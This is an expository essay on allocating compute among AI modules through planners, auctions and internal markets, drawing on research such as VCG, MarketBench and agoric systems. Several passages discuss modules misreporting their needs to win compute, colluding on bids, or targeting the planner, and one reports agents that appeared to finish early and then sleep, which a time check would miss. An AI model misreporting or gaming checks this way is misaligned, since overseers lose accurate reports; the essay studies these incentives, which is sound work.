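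Suppose module 1 has two stages. In x hours, a search stage finds m = 5√(2x) useful passages, and a writing stage that needs hardly any compute turns them into work worth 100 ln(m). The combined value is 50 ln(x) plus a constant, so the best split of hours is the same as before. With 50 hours, the search finds 50 passages. Another passage would add 2 units of value, and another hour would find half a passage, so another hour is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is again the shadow price. Backpropagation would calculate it by the same multiplication.

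Suppose the stages were competing firms. A writing firm would pay up to 2 for another passage. A search firm that could sell passages at that price would pay up to 1 for another hour of compute. The value of the final product would pass back along the supply chain, multiplied at each stage by the extra output that stage could produce per extra unit of input.

Gradients resemble market prices only once the market has settled, and only if no firm is large enough to move prices by itself. The likeness also changes when two modules use the same input. Two firms have to divide a tonne of steel, but two modules can both read the whole of a passage, so the passage's gradient is the sum of its values to both. Compute has to be divided like steel, though modules can share much of what they produce with it. Gradients also describe only very small changes, so they are little help in deciding whether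 to start an agent that will either fix a bug or fail.

Backpropagation is also closer to planning than to trade. One procedure with full access to every stage calculates every gradient, and parameters can't save up, refuse a price or go bankrupt, as traders in a market can. Backpropagation shows that a central calculation can produce useful prices, but not that a market of modules with their own objectives would arrive at them.

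### Language models as planners

A language-model orchestrator goes through the same cycle, but usually without explicit value curves. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes an orchestrator that can act on the task directly, delegate a subtask or finish at each step. When it delegates, it creates a sub-agent and chooses its instructions, context, tools and model. Choosing the model is largely a decision about compute, because larger models use more compute per token.

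The orchestrator can have very limited information. In *SAGE* (2026), it is given only the names of the available agents and their actions when it breaks a user's request into subtasks. Each subtask then goes to a group of three language-model modules. The first selects tools, the second writes the calls to them, and the third compares the results with the subtask and either marks it finished or sends it back for another round. This cycle allows observation and revision, but the initial estimate of what an agent can do depends on how well the agent was named.

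*AOrchestra* includes a price, λ, in the orchestrator's training objective, which subtracts λ times the cost from performance. The cost may count tokens, tool calls, time or money. The designer chooses λ directly and accepts whatever total cost results, whereas in the running example the limit of 100 hours determined λ. In that example, a designer who guessed a price of 0.8 would get requests for 125 hours, 25 more than the system has, and one who guessed 1.25 would leave 20 hours idle and lose 22 units of value. If the compute limit is fixed, it is safer to set the total and let it determine the price.

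*A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (Garnier, 2026) models an orchestrator that adjusts its prices by excess demand, as Lange's board did. Agents are firms, and the orchestrator is the only consumer. Garnier proves that the prices settle if each round of adjustment brings any two starting points closer together. The orchestrator can ensure this by reacting less sharply to prices as the chain of agents gets longer. The proof also assumes that an agent that can do two things can do any mixture of them, which is doubtful for agents that make all-or-nothing tool calls. Garnier leaves open what happens when agents have objectives of their own.

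The orchestrator's work grows with the number of modules. If 999 helpers each send a 200-token progress report, the orchestrator has to read about 200,000 tokens per round before it decides anything. The number of pairs that might need to share work grows even faster, from 45 with ten modules to 499,500 with 1,000. *SAGE* notes that small models can struggle to choose the right function as the number of tools grows, and that some model providers limit how many tools a model can have, for example to 128.

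### Where planning breaks

Shalizi thinks mathematical planning is entirely possible when the data are good, the objective is clear and the problem is small enough, and that the size limit will keep rising with computing power. An AI system can fail to meet any one of these conditions.

The planner's data may be out of date. Suppose module 2 finds a promising lead just after the planner has issued the shares, and its a rises from 30 to 60. The best split is now 38.5, 46.2 and 15.4 hours, and keeping the old one loses 7.5 units of value. This is almost as large as the loss from module 3's false report. Revising the plan also uses compute. If that compute came out of the same 100 hours, revising would be worthwhile only if it took less than 5.6 of them.

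Hou and Yurtsever measured the effect of out-of-date prices by switching a model's training data from books to computer code halfway through. Their balancer changes each expert's bias in proportion to the size of the imbalance, while DeepSeek's rule uses only its direction. Just after the switch, imbalance rose briefly under their balancer because its biases had fitted the books so closely, but it then recovered. By the end of training with 64 experts, the busiest expert's load was 40% above its fair share, compared with 80% under DeepSeek's rule and 127% with an auxiliary loss.

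A planner that reacts too quickly corrects for fluctuations that have already passed, because loads vary by chance from one batch to the next and a correction takes effect only on the following batch. Hou and Yurtsever therefore recommend adding up past errors, so that chance variations cancel out and lasting ones accumulate.

The planner may also divide the task badly. The formula in the running example adds up the modules' values, which assumes that no module's work depends on another's. Suppose three modules write parts of a program that is useful only if all three parts work, and each part has a 90% chance of working. Raising one part's chance by one percentage point raises the whole program's chance by 0.81 points. If another part's chance falls to 50%, the same improvement adds only 0.45 points. The value of an hour for one module depends on the other modules' chances of success, so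 a planner that used separate value curves would misjudge it.

Sometimes a planner does better not to divide a task at all. *OrchBench* (2026) used a simulation to compare teams with single agents under different limits on how much text an single agent could hold at once. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, teams scored 0.302 higher for quality on average, because a single agent had to keep compressing its notes. At 128,000 tokens, the average advantage was only 0.007 and came from the largest problems, which had 100 subtasks each. Teams did worse in 82% of the combinations of model and problem. Dividing a task uses extra tokens and can lose information at every handover, so a planner needs to weigh both against the benefit of more working memory.

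Finally, every decision has to pass through the planner. If each decision takes 10 seconds and each module needs a new task every 10 minutes, one planner can keep at most 60 modules busy. Better modules may not compensate for a weak planner. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that could reason before acting scored 23.0 on a benchmark of general assistant tasks with 1.7-billion-parameter sub-agents and 23.6 with 32-billion-parameter ones. These were small models with low scores, so the result may not hold for stronger ones, but it suggests that extra compute can help more in the planner than in the modules. Concentrating decisions in the planner also makes it an obvious target for a module trying to get more compute.

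A central planner can reduce its workload by dividing compute among groups and letting a sub-planner in each group divide it further. With 1,000 modules in groups of about 32, no planner would deal with more than about 32 others. Prices can coordinate the groups. If every sub-planner uses the same price, an hour of compute has the same marginal value everywhere, and the central planner needs only each group's total request. But this works only if the sub-planners can estimate what another hour is worth. Decentralising further also has a drawback. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?* suggests, as a "seriously underbaked thought", that the less a centre has to know, the more markets the participants may need, and the more prices they have to follow.

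## Getting modules to report their needs truthfully

Suppose module 3 in the running example reports 80 for its value of *a* instead of the true 20. The planner sees 50, 30 and 80, and allocates 31.25, 18.75 and 50 hours. Module 3 gains 18.3 units of value, the other two lose 37.6 between them, and the system's total value is 19.3 units below its maximum, compared with 7.9 when module 3 reported 50. Reporting a larger number always brings more hours, so module 3 does best by reporting the largest number the planner accepts. If all three modules did that, the planner would split the hours equally and learn nothing from the reports.

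The usual remedy in economics is to make each module pay for the compute it gets. The payment has to follow a particular rule, because some obvious rules stop modules from exaggerating their needs but give them a reason to understate them.

### The second-price auction

The simplest case is an auction for one indivisible item, such as the next hour on a particular chip. In a second-price auction, each module submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that every bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to it.

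To see why, suppose the hour is worth 10 to a module, and let p be the highest bid from anyone else.

- If p is 7, a bid of 10 wins the hour for 7, which is a profit of 3. Any other bid above 7 wins at the same price, and any bid below 7 gives up the profit.
- If p is 12, a bid of 10 loses and the profit is zero. Any other bid below 12 also loses, and any bid above 12 wins the hour at a loss of 2.

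The same reasoning works for every p below or above 10, and if p is exactly 10, the profit is zero whether the module wins or loses. So no bid does better than a bid of 10, and the module doesn't need to guess what the others will do. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) explains that the key step is that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, a bid of 10 could never make a profit, so the module would have to guess p and bid slightly more.

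### Charging each module for what the others lose

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule (VCG) extends this idea to any allocation problem. The planner collects every module's report and picks the allocation with the highest total reported value. It then charges each module the amount its presence reduces the value the others get. With a single item, the winner keeps the runner-up from getting it, so the winner pays the runner-up's bid, as in the second-price auction.

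In the running example, the honest payments are:

| Module | Hours it gets | The others' hours with it | The others' hours without it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 and 20 | 60 and 40 | 50 ln(2) = 34.7 |
| 2 | 30 | 50 and 20 | 71.4 and 28.6 | 70 ln(1/0.7) = 25.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 and 30 | 62.5 and 37.5 | 80 ln(1.25) = 17.9 |

If module 3 reports 80, the others get 31.25 and 18.75 hours, half of what they would have had without module 3. Its payment becomes 80 ln(2), or 55.5, which is 37.6 more than if it had told the truth. It gains only 18.3 from the extra hours, so the lie leaves it 19.3 worse off, the same amount the system loses.

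The two losses match because of how the rule works. Let vᵢ(x) be module i's true value for an allocation x, let Oᵢ(x) be the total value that the other modules report for x, and let Bᵢ be the most they could have had without module i. The payment is Bᵢ − Oᵢ(x), so what module i has left after paying is

vᵢ(x) + Oᵢ(x) − Bᵢ.

Module i can't affect Bᵢ, so it does best when the planner chooses the x that maximises vᵢ(x) + Oᵢ(x). The planner maximises the same sum, but with the module's reported value in place of its true one. An honest report makes the two sums identical, even if the other modules are lying.

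A large module can push down the shadow price if the planner calculates it from the reports, so the simpler rule of charging that price for every hour would reward false reports. With truthful reports, the price would be 1.0 and the modules would pay 50, 30 and 20. But module 1 would do best by reporting about 31 instead of 50. It would get 38 hours, pay less for each, and leave the system 2.9 units below its best. VCG payments are lower than 50, 30 and 20 because the hours a module takes would not all be worth 1.0 to the others. Without module 3, for example, the other two would gain 1.0 from the first extra hour but only 0.8 from the twentieth. With thousands of small modules, the two sets of payments would be almost the same, and charging the shadow price would work nearly as well.

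VCG also takes more computation than a plain price. The planner has to find the best allocation once with all the modules and once without each of them, so 1,000 modules require solving 1,001 problems. These are easy to solve with logarithmic value curves, but not with all-or-nothing requests. If the planner settles for approximate solutions, the proof that truthful reporting is best no longer applies, because a false report might lead the planner to a better solution.

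### Surpluses, deficits and collusion

When all three modules report truthfully, their payments add up to 77.5, and somebody has to keep them. If the planner returned the total to the modules in equal shares, module 3 would do best by reporting about 34 instead of 20, because exaggerating raises everyone's payments and module 3 would get a third of the increase back. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no rule can always find the best allocation, make truthful reporting the best strategy whatever the others do, and return exactly what it collects.

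A surplus is less of a problem in software than in an economy of people. The operator can delete the credits without losing any processor time, and issue new budgets by a formula that ignores the modules' reports. A deficit is worse, and can arise when the planner buys work instead of selling processor time. Suppose a program worth 100 needs contributions from two modules, each of which would use compute worth 10. Because both are essential, VCG pays each module 90 (the value of the program minus the other module's cost), so the planner pays 180 in total for a program worth 100.

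Under VCG, each module does best by reporting truthfully if it acts alone, but a group can gain by misreporting together. In the chip auction, suppose the hour is worth 10 to one module and 7 to another. If the second bids zero, the first gets the hour for nothing instead of paying 7, and can bid zero in a later auction in return. The hour still goes to the module that values it most, but an operator who used the price to decide whether to rent more chips would see no shortage. If all three modules in the running example reported a tenth of their true values, they would get the same hours for a tenth of the payments. That agreement would be harder to keep, because module 3 could break it by reporting its true 20 and get 71 hours for a payment of only 10.

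### What a payment means to a module

The proof assumes that a module's objective counts each credit it pays as a loss of one unit of value. If module 3's objective counts a credit as only half a unit, its best report under VCG is 40. In general, its best report is 20 divided by the weight it puts on a credit, so a module that puts no weight on credits will exaggerate as much as it can.

A designer can make credits matter to a module by subtracting its payments from the score used to train it. Credits also matter if the module can later spend them on compute that serves its objective. This second incentive disappears if the operator refills every budget regardless of spending, or if the module is on its last task and its unspent credits are about to expire.

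Telling a language model that it has money may be enough to make it report truthfully. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked three models to predict whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. In half of the runs, the predictors also bet a fictional currency, LLMCoin, and were told to maximise their final balance. The coins bought nothing, but the size of a bet indicated how likely the prediction was to be right. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right 168 times out of 170, while bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time. Overall accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant in this small pilot. The predictors had no objective that conflicted with winning coins, so the experiment doesn't show that charging play money would restrain a module with such an objective.

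A designer who can set a module's objective may not need payments. Under VCG, a module's net gain after payment equals the system's total value minus an amount the module can't affect. The payments therefore give a self-interested module the same incentives as one trained to maximise the total. If training reliably instils that objective, module 3 will report 20 without paying anything.

Payments are most useful when the designer can't train a module to maximize the system's total score, as with a rented module. Even when the designer controls the training, the total can be a poor training signal, because in a team of 1,000 agents it barely reflects what any one of them did. The designer can instead train each module on the total minus an estimate of what the others would have achieved without it. This equals an honest module's net gain under VCG, so the math behind VCG payments is useful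 for training even if no payments are made.

### When a module misjudges itself

An incentive-compatible rule doesn't correct errors in a module's own estimate. If module 3 wrongly estimates its value of *a* as 80, it will truthfully report 80, and the system will lose the same 19.3 units as before. VCG would charge module 3 heavily, and repeated mistakes would drain its budget, but the system would already have misallocated the hours.

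Recent language models are good at bidding truthfully when they are told what an item is worth to them. Zhu and colleagues gave each bidder in a second-price auction an exact value between $0 and $49. Four older models, including GPT-4o, bid too low by $0.50 to $5.30 on average, often because they tried to keep a profit margin, as if they would have to pay their own bids. For a group of newer models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the average error was 3 cents. But one rewording of the rules, which described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, raised Sonnet 5's average error to $8.70, though it didn't affect GPT-5. In many of those cases, Sonnet 5 had correctly worked out the best strategy for a first-price auction instead.

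A mathematical guarantee that honesty is the best strategy also doesn't reliably predict how language models will behave. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) studied mechanisms that use ranked preferences instead of payments to assign places, such as school places. Language-model agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did in comparable experiments. But they were not always more truthful under one rule that has this guarantee than under a rule that lacks it.

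A bigger problem is that modules may misjudge what they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them. The models accepted or declined contracts roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but every model's estimates were too high. Some models, including several versions of Claude Sonnet, earned more as they saw their own failures, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete.

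### MarketBench

In *MarketBench*, released in April 2026, Andrey Fradkin and Rohit Krishnan tested whether models can predict their own performance well enough to take part in a market. They gave six models 93 software problems taken from real projects. Before each attempt, the model had to forecast its chance of success and the number of tokens it would use. Fradkin and Krishnan then used the forecasts to simulate an auction.

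| Model | Stated chance of success | Pass rate | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
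| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The models had similar pass rates on the tasks, between 75% and 81%, but their average stated confidence ranged from 61% to 93%. Only the two Claude models made better forecasts than a baseline that gave the average pass rate for every task. All six models used more tokens than they had forecast, and the typical forecast was about a fifth of the actual number.

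The auction had one bidder at a time, and a random reserve price between $0 and $1 took the place of rivals. A model won a task if its bid was below the reserve. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated each bid as the payment at which the model should expect to break even:

bid = (token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p,

where p is the model's forecast chance of success and $2 is the penalty for failing. If the token cost is negligible, a forecast of 93% gives a bid of $0.15, which wins about 85% of the time. A forecast below 67% gives a bid above $1, which never wins. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved the same share of the tasks, but Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. The mechanism was incentive compatible, so the difference came from what the models reported about themselves and not from strategic bidding. A bidder that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would have earned $0.385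 per task with GPT-5.2's abilities, compared with the $0.006 that GPT-5.2 earned.

Fradkin and Krishnan then showed each model a short record of its performance on the other tasks, including its pass rate, its usual confidence and how far it underestimated its token use. Average confidence rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the average pass rate of 79.0%. Token forecasts rose from 19% to 25% of actual use. But average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task, and the forecasts of success were still slightly worse than giving the average pass rate every time.

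Fradkin and Krishnan explain in their blog post *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)* that a bidder can be right on average and still be useless for allocation. A model that forecast 79% for every task would have almost perfect average confidence, but its bids would give no information about which tasks it should get. The record corrected the models' overall confidence but did little to help them tell one task from another.

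A live trial on 50 of the tasks also gave the market no clear advantage. The six models bid for each task, and if the winner failed, a different model could try. The market solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in a repeat. Under the same conditions as the repeat, a single language model that assigned the tasks centrally solved 27, and a market whose bidders had seen their own records solved 28. The market's two runs differed by six tasks, which is more than the repeat differed from either alternative, so these results aren't enough to rank the methods.

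Forecasting also uses compute. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tested eight models on 500 similar tasks and let them inspect the code before they forecast their token use. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task itself. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens on the forecast as on the task and still did moderately well, so a useful forecast can take little compute.

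### Paying for results

One response to poor self-knowledge is to make a module's payment depend on its results. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction in which models compete to answer a buyer's question. Each bidder reports its chance of success p and its cost c, and the buyer calculates a score of Vp − c, where V is the value of a good answer. The highest score wins if it is positive. The winner then answers the question, receiving V − H if the buyer's evaluator accepts the answer and paying H if the evaluator rejects it, where H is the runner-up's score (or zero if that is negative).

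In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, V is 20. The best bidder has a 95% chance of success and a cost of 13.8, which gives a score of 5.25, and the runner-up's score is 4.81. The winner receives 15.19 if its answer is accepted, a profit of 1.39. If the evaluator rejects the answer, the winner pays 4.81 and loses 18.61 including its costs. On average it gains 0.44, the difference between the two scores. As in the second-price auction, its report affects whether it wins but not what it then receives or owes, so it does best by reporting the score it expects. The mechanism also needs a way to collect from a module that fails, and Chen and colleagues suggest a deposit paid in advance.

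The auction is "error-aware" because it allows for bidders misjudging their chances and the evaluator misjudging answers. A bidder's best report is based on its chance of *satisfying the evaluator*, which may differ from its chance of being right. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss from both kinds of error is at most 2VL(M₁ + M₂), where M₁ and M₂ measure the typical sizes of the evaluator's and the bidders' errors, and L is the steepest rate at which ability turns into probability of success. The auction limits this loss but does not make bidders better at judging their chances. In the simulation L is 0.25, so the limit is 10 × (M₁ + M₂). The best possible allocation is worth only 5.25, so the guarantee means little unless the two errors add up to less than about 0.5.

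The proof of honesty assumes that rival bids reveal nothing about a bidder's own chances. This is doubtful for copies of one model, because if nine copies predict that they will fail, the tenth should probably lower its own estimate. Chen and colleagues show that a bidder can then gain by lying, but by at most V times the largest change that a rival's score could make to the bidder's estimate. With V at 20, a change of five percentage points would allow a gain of up to 1 unit, more than twice the winner's average profit in the simulation.

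On six standard benchmarks, the auction did better than five central routers, but often only slightly. Its lead over the best router ranged from 0.0003 to 0.030 on a measure of average quality across a range of costs. The 11 models in this test were fairly old and didn't forecast their own success. Chen and colleagues trained small networks on past results to make the forecasts, and a planner could have used the same networks. Better self-knowledge could improve results by much more than the auction's lead. When the researchers mixed 10% of the true outcome into each forecast, the score on a general-knowledge benchmark rose from 0.785 to 0.900.

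### Newer models and trained self-knowledge

Overconfidence persists in models released since MarketBench, though its size varies. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models, before they took any action, to forecast their success at tasks in a computer terminal. On the easier of two benchmarks, forecasts were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Both gaps widened on the harder benchmark. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) measured confidence in finished answers, which is a different skill. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

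A planner can't correct for these errors with a single factor, because models err in different directions on different quantities. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly overestimate how long a task will take them, whereas the models in the earlier token studies underestimated how many tokens they would use. The time a module spends is also weak evidence of what it needed. When the researchers asked agents to work for a set period, Astra's running time typically differed from the request by a factor of 1.2, compared with 2.9 for Fable 5.1. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish early and then slept, which a planner would have missed if it checked only whether a module had used its hours.

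It may help to ask modules to rate the effort a task would need and their own ability to do it, rather than their confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that these ratings predicted success better than stated confidence did. The advantage was largest for open-source models and harder tasks.

Training can also make an agent's reports more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had an agent state its confidence at every step of a task and rewarded it for how well these statements matched the final outcome. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent remained just as good at the tasks. Most of the improvement came from the agent recognising at the first step which tasks it would fail, information that MarketBench's bidders lacked. The agent found it harder to tell a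 good attempt from a bad one at the same task, so its forecasts would be less useful to a planner deciding whether to stop an attempt halfway through.

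## Markets for processor time and memory

The models in MarketBench bid for whole tasks. A simpler kind of internal market sells processor time and memory directly and lets each buyer decide how to use them. People have tried this since the 1960s. In *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968), the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described a scheme for sharing a PDP-1, a computer that only one person could use at a time. Miller and Drexler (1988) summarise the rules in *Markets and Computation*. Users bid tokens, on paper, for particular blocks of time. A higher bid displaced a lower one, and the loser could try for a cheaper block at a less popular hour. The market allocated only the hours, and somebody still had to decide whose work mattered most, because users with higher priority received more tokens.

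### Property rights for programs

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler wanted programs to bid for computing resources themselves. They called such systems *agoric*, after the agora, the Greek marketplace. Hardware owners charge programs for processor time and storage, programs charge one another for services, and the end user ultimately pays for everything. If one person owns all the hardware and programs, the money circulates internally and serves only to show what things cost.

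Miller and Drexler's argument starts from *encapsulation*, the practice of preventing one part of a program from reading or changing another part's data except by sending that part a message. Programmers adopted it because large programs kept failing when one part altered data that another relied on. Miller and Drexler argued that computer science had "reinvented the notion of property rights", but only for data. Processor time was still common property. Under a round-robin scheduler, which gives every running process an equal turn, two modules running one process each split the processor equally. If one of them starts eight more processes, it gets 90% of the processor's time. If processes had to pay for their turns, the extra eight would have to share their module's budget.

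Prices can also account for how much each program gains from a particular machine, which a priority ranking can't. In one of Miller and Drexler's examples, a theorem prover and a simulation of fluid flow compete for the faster of two machines. The prover has higher priority but would run almost as well on the slower machine, while the simulation needs special hardware that only the faster one has. Suppose the prover's work is worth 10 on the fast machine and 9 on the slow one, and the simulation's is worth 8 and 1. A scheduler that follows priority gives the prover the fast machine, for a total value of 11. If the fast machine has a price of 4 and the slow one is free, the prover does better on the slow machine and the simulation on the fast one, for a total value of 17.

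### An auction with rising bids

When programs bid for processor time, a program needs the processor in order to bid. If the price stays above its last bid, the program never runs and so cannot raise its bid. Drexler and Miller (1988) address this problem in *Incentive Engineering*.

Their solution was to make waiting bids rise automatically. Each program chooses a starting bid and a rate of increase, and a second-price auction among the waiting bids allocates each slice of time. Starting bids are capped so that newcomers cannot keep outbidding a program whose bid rises at the fastest permitted rate, which ensures that it will eventually run. A program in no hurry can choose a slower rate and will then tend to run when the price is low.

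If a program restarts its bid from zero after each turn, its share of processor time is roughly the rate at which it raises the bid divided by the price of a slice. When there are many similar bids, the price settles near the sum of all the rates. If the modules in the running example raised their bids by 50, 30 and 20 credits per slice, the price would be about 100 and they would get roughly 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If all programs restart their bids from zero and raise them at the same rate, they take turns.

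### Rent and eviction

Memory differs from processor time because programs hold it for long periods, so Drexler and Miller proposed renting it out. The auctioneer fills the memory from the highest bid down and stops at the first request that doesn't fit. That failed bid sets the rent everyone pays. On a machine with ten megabytes and a limit of 100 kilobytes per request, less than 1% of the memory would go unused as long as demand exceeded supply.

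Charging rent for memory also offers a way to delete data that nobody needs. Most programming languages have a *garbage collector*, which removes data that no running program can reach. This is hard when data on one company's machine refers to data on another's, which refers back to the first. Each piece appears to be needed because the other refers to it, even if nothing else uses either of them. Under Drexler and Miller's scheme, an object earns its rent from fees for its services, or from retainers that other objects pay to keep it available. Two objects used only by each other have no outside income, so they run out of money and the owners of the memory evict them.

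Charging rent for memory creates a problem for objects that are valuable but rarely used. Drexler and Miller's example is a plan for dealing with an asteroid impact. Several clients may benefit from keeping it, but each has an incentive to let the others pay. They proposed treating a retainer as an investment, so that whoever uses the object later pays a surcharge to those who paid to keep it. This requires an estimate of future use, which is least reliable for emergencies. In an AI system, a shutdown routine or a monitor for rare faults would have the same problem, so the overseer should pay its rent or exempt it.

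Drexler and Miller's *Markets and Computation* describes three ranges of scale. Large programs can negotiate, middle-sized ones can at least keep accounts to guide planning, and very small objects should belong to a "firm" that runs without internal prices. Bookkeeping for objects that small would use more resources than it saved.

### Spawn

The agoric papers were designs, but Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built *Spawn*, a working market that sold idle time on a network of office workstations. Each idle machine auctioned its next slice of time, typically a minute long, and the winner had the machine to itself. A program still running when its slice ended could continue if it paid the going price. Otherwise Spawn stopped it, and any unsaved work was lost.

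Spawn's main invention was its way of funding large jobs. A job began as one task with a steady income, and could start subtasks on other machines by giving them part of that income, which they could divide again among their own subtasks. No task could create money, so a job could not increase its claim on the network by starting more subtasks. A job spread to more machines when prices were low, because its income paid for more of them, and shrank when prices rose.

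The tests used simulations that were easy to split into independent pieces. Spawn did about 90% as much work as the same machines could have done without a market. Doubling the time slices to two minutes cut the loss from 10.3% to 7.6%. Jobs also got processor time roughly in proportion to their funding. In one simulated network of 64 machines, three jobs with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 got processor time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1.

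These results show that the market allocated resources in line with the funding, but they don't show that the funding was right. Human administrators decided how much money each user got. Subtasks usually bid everything they had, so the average price was the flow of money into the system divided by the number of machines. The market did more when machines differed. Jobs valued one model of workstation at 1.4 times another because it was faster, and its price settled at about 1.7 times the other's.

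Prices were also unstable. Waldspurger and colleagues simulated a single repeated auction with three bidders whose funds grew by $1, $2 and $3 per round. The price averaged $6, as expected, but kept swinging between $3 and $8. They concluded that it would be simpler to skip the auction and divide the processor directly in proportion to funding.

### Dividing compute in proportion to bids

Under the *proportional-share rule*, each module submits a bid, pays it, and gets a share of the compute equal to its bid divided by the total of all bids. If module i bids wᵢ and the bids add up to W, it gets 100wᵢ/W hours in the running example, at a price of W/100 per hour. Linux's weights follow the same formula, but nobody pays for them. This matters because, as *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* points out, users who can set their own weights will always ask for the highest one.

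If the modules value a credit as much as a unit of work and treat the price p as fixed, one more credit buys 1/p hours, so module i raises its bid until aᵢ/xᵢ = p. Its bid, pxᵢ, is then aᵢ. The bids are 50, 30 and 20, the price is 1.0, and the split is the best one. Johari (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation*, credits the general result to the mathematician Frank Kelly.

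A module with a large market share will factor in how much its own bid raises the price. If its share is s, another credit buys only (1 − s)/p hours, so it stops raising its bid when (1 − s)aᵢ/xᵢ = p. Solving this for all three modules gives sᵢ = aᵢ/(aᵢ + W). The shares must add up to 1, so W is about 63.6.

| Module | Bid if it ignores its effect on the price | Hours | Bid if it anticipates the effect | Hours |
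|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 28.0 | 44.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 20.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 15.2 | 23.9 |
| Price per hour | 1.00 | | 0.64 | |

All three bid less than before, but module 1 cuts its bid the most because it has the largest effect on the price. The system loses only 0.8 units of value, compared with 6.9 for an equal split and 7.9 when module 3 exaggerated to the planner. A module no longer gains by exaggerating. If module 3 bid 50 while the others kept to their bids in the table, it would get 50.8 hours but end up 19.7 units worse off after paying.

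The price is distorted more than the allocation. If the operator could rent extra hours for 0.80 each, it should do so, because the shadow price is 1.0, but an operator relying on the market price of 0.64 would decline. The distortion shrinks as the market grows. With ten copies of each module sharing 1,000 hours, the price would be 0.96, and each copy would get 49.4, 30.2 or 20.4 hours, depending on its module.

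In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved that, under certain conditions, bidders who anticipate their effect on the price still produce at least three quarters of the best possible total value. In the worst case, one large module produces 1 unit of value per hour and many small ones produce 0.5 each. The small modules keep the price at 0.5 credits per hour. The large module stops raising its bid once it has half the hours, because by then another credit buys it only one more hour. If there are 100 hours to allocate, the total value is 50 × 1 + 50 × 0.5 = 75, while giving them all to the large module would produce 100.

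The guarantee needs at least two bidders, because a lone bidder gets everything for any positive bid and can always do better by bidding less. Each module's value must also rise with its hours, with each extra hour worth no more than the one before, and the value per hour must be finite even at zero hours. Logarithmic curves break the last condition because they are infinitely steep at zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the running example, although the loss there is small. All-or-nothing tasks are a more serious exception. If two agents each need 60 hours to finish anything and bid the same amount, each gets 50 hours and neither finishes. The bound also changes when the system can rent extra compute. In a follow-up subtitled *The Case of Elastic Supply*, Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2006) found a maximum loss of about 34% when supply can grow at a rising cost.

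All these results assume that unspent credits are worth something to a module. If credits have no other use, every module bids its whole budget, and equal budgets produce an equal split. Bids from a fixed budget can still be informative if there are several things to buy. *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters* (Feldman, Lai and Zhang, 2005) studies users who divide a fixed budget among many machines. A user who bids more for one machine has less to bid for the others, so the bids show which machines the user prefers.

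### Google's internal market

Later markets sold time on larger systems. Nisan (1998) reported on POPCORN, which sold processor time across the internet. AuYoung, Chun and colleagues (*Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, 2007) ran auctions for PlanetLab, a network of machines shared by researchers, and for a large collection of networked sensors. Some users couldn't or wouldn't accept the uncertainty of an auction, so the team let them buy immediately at a higher price. The team also recommended taxing savings to help manage users' budgets.

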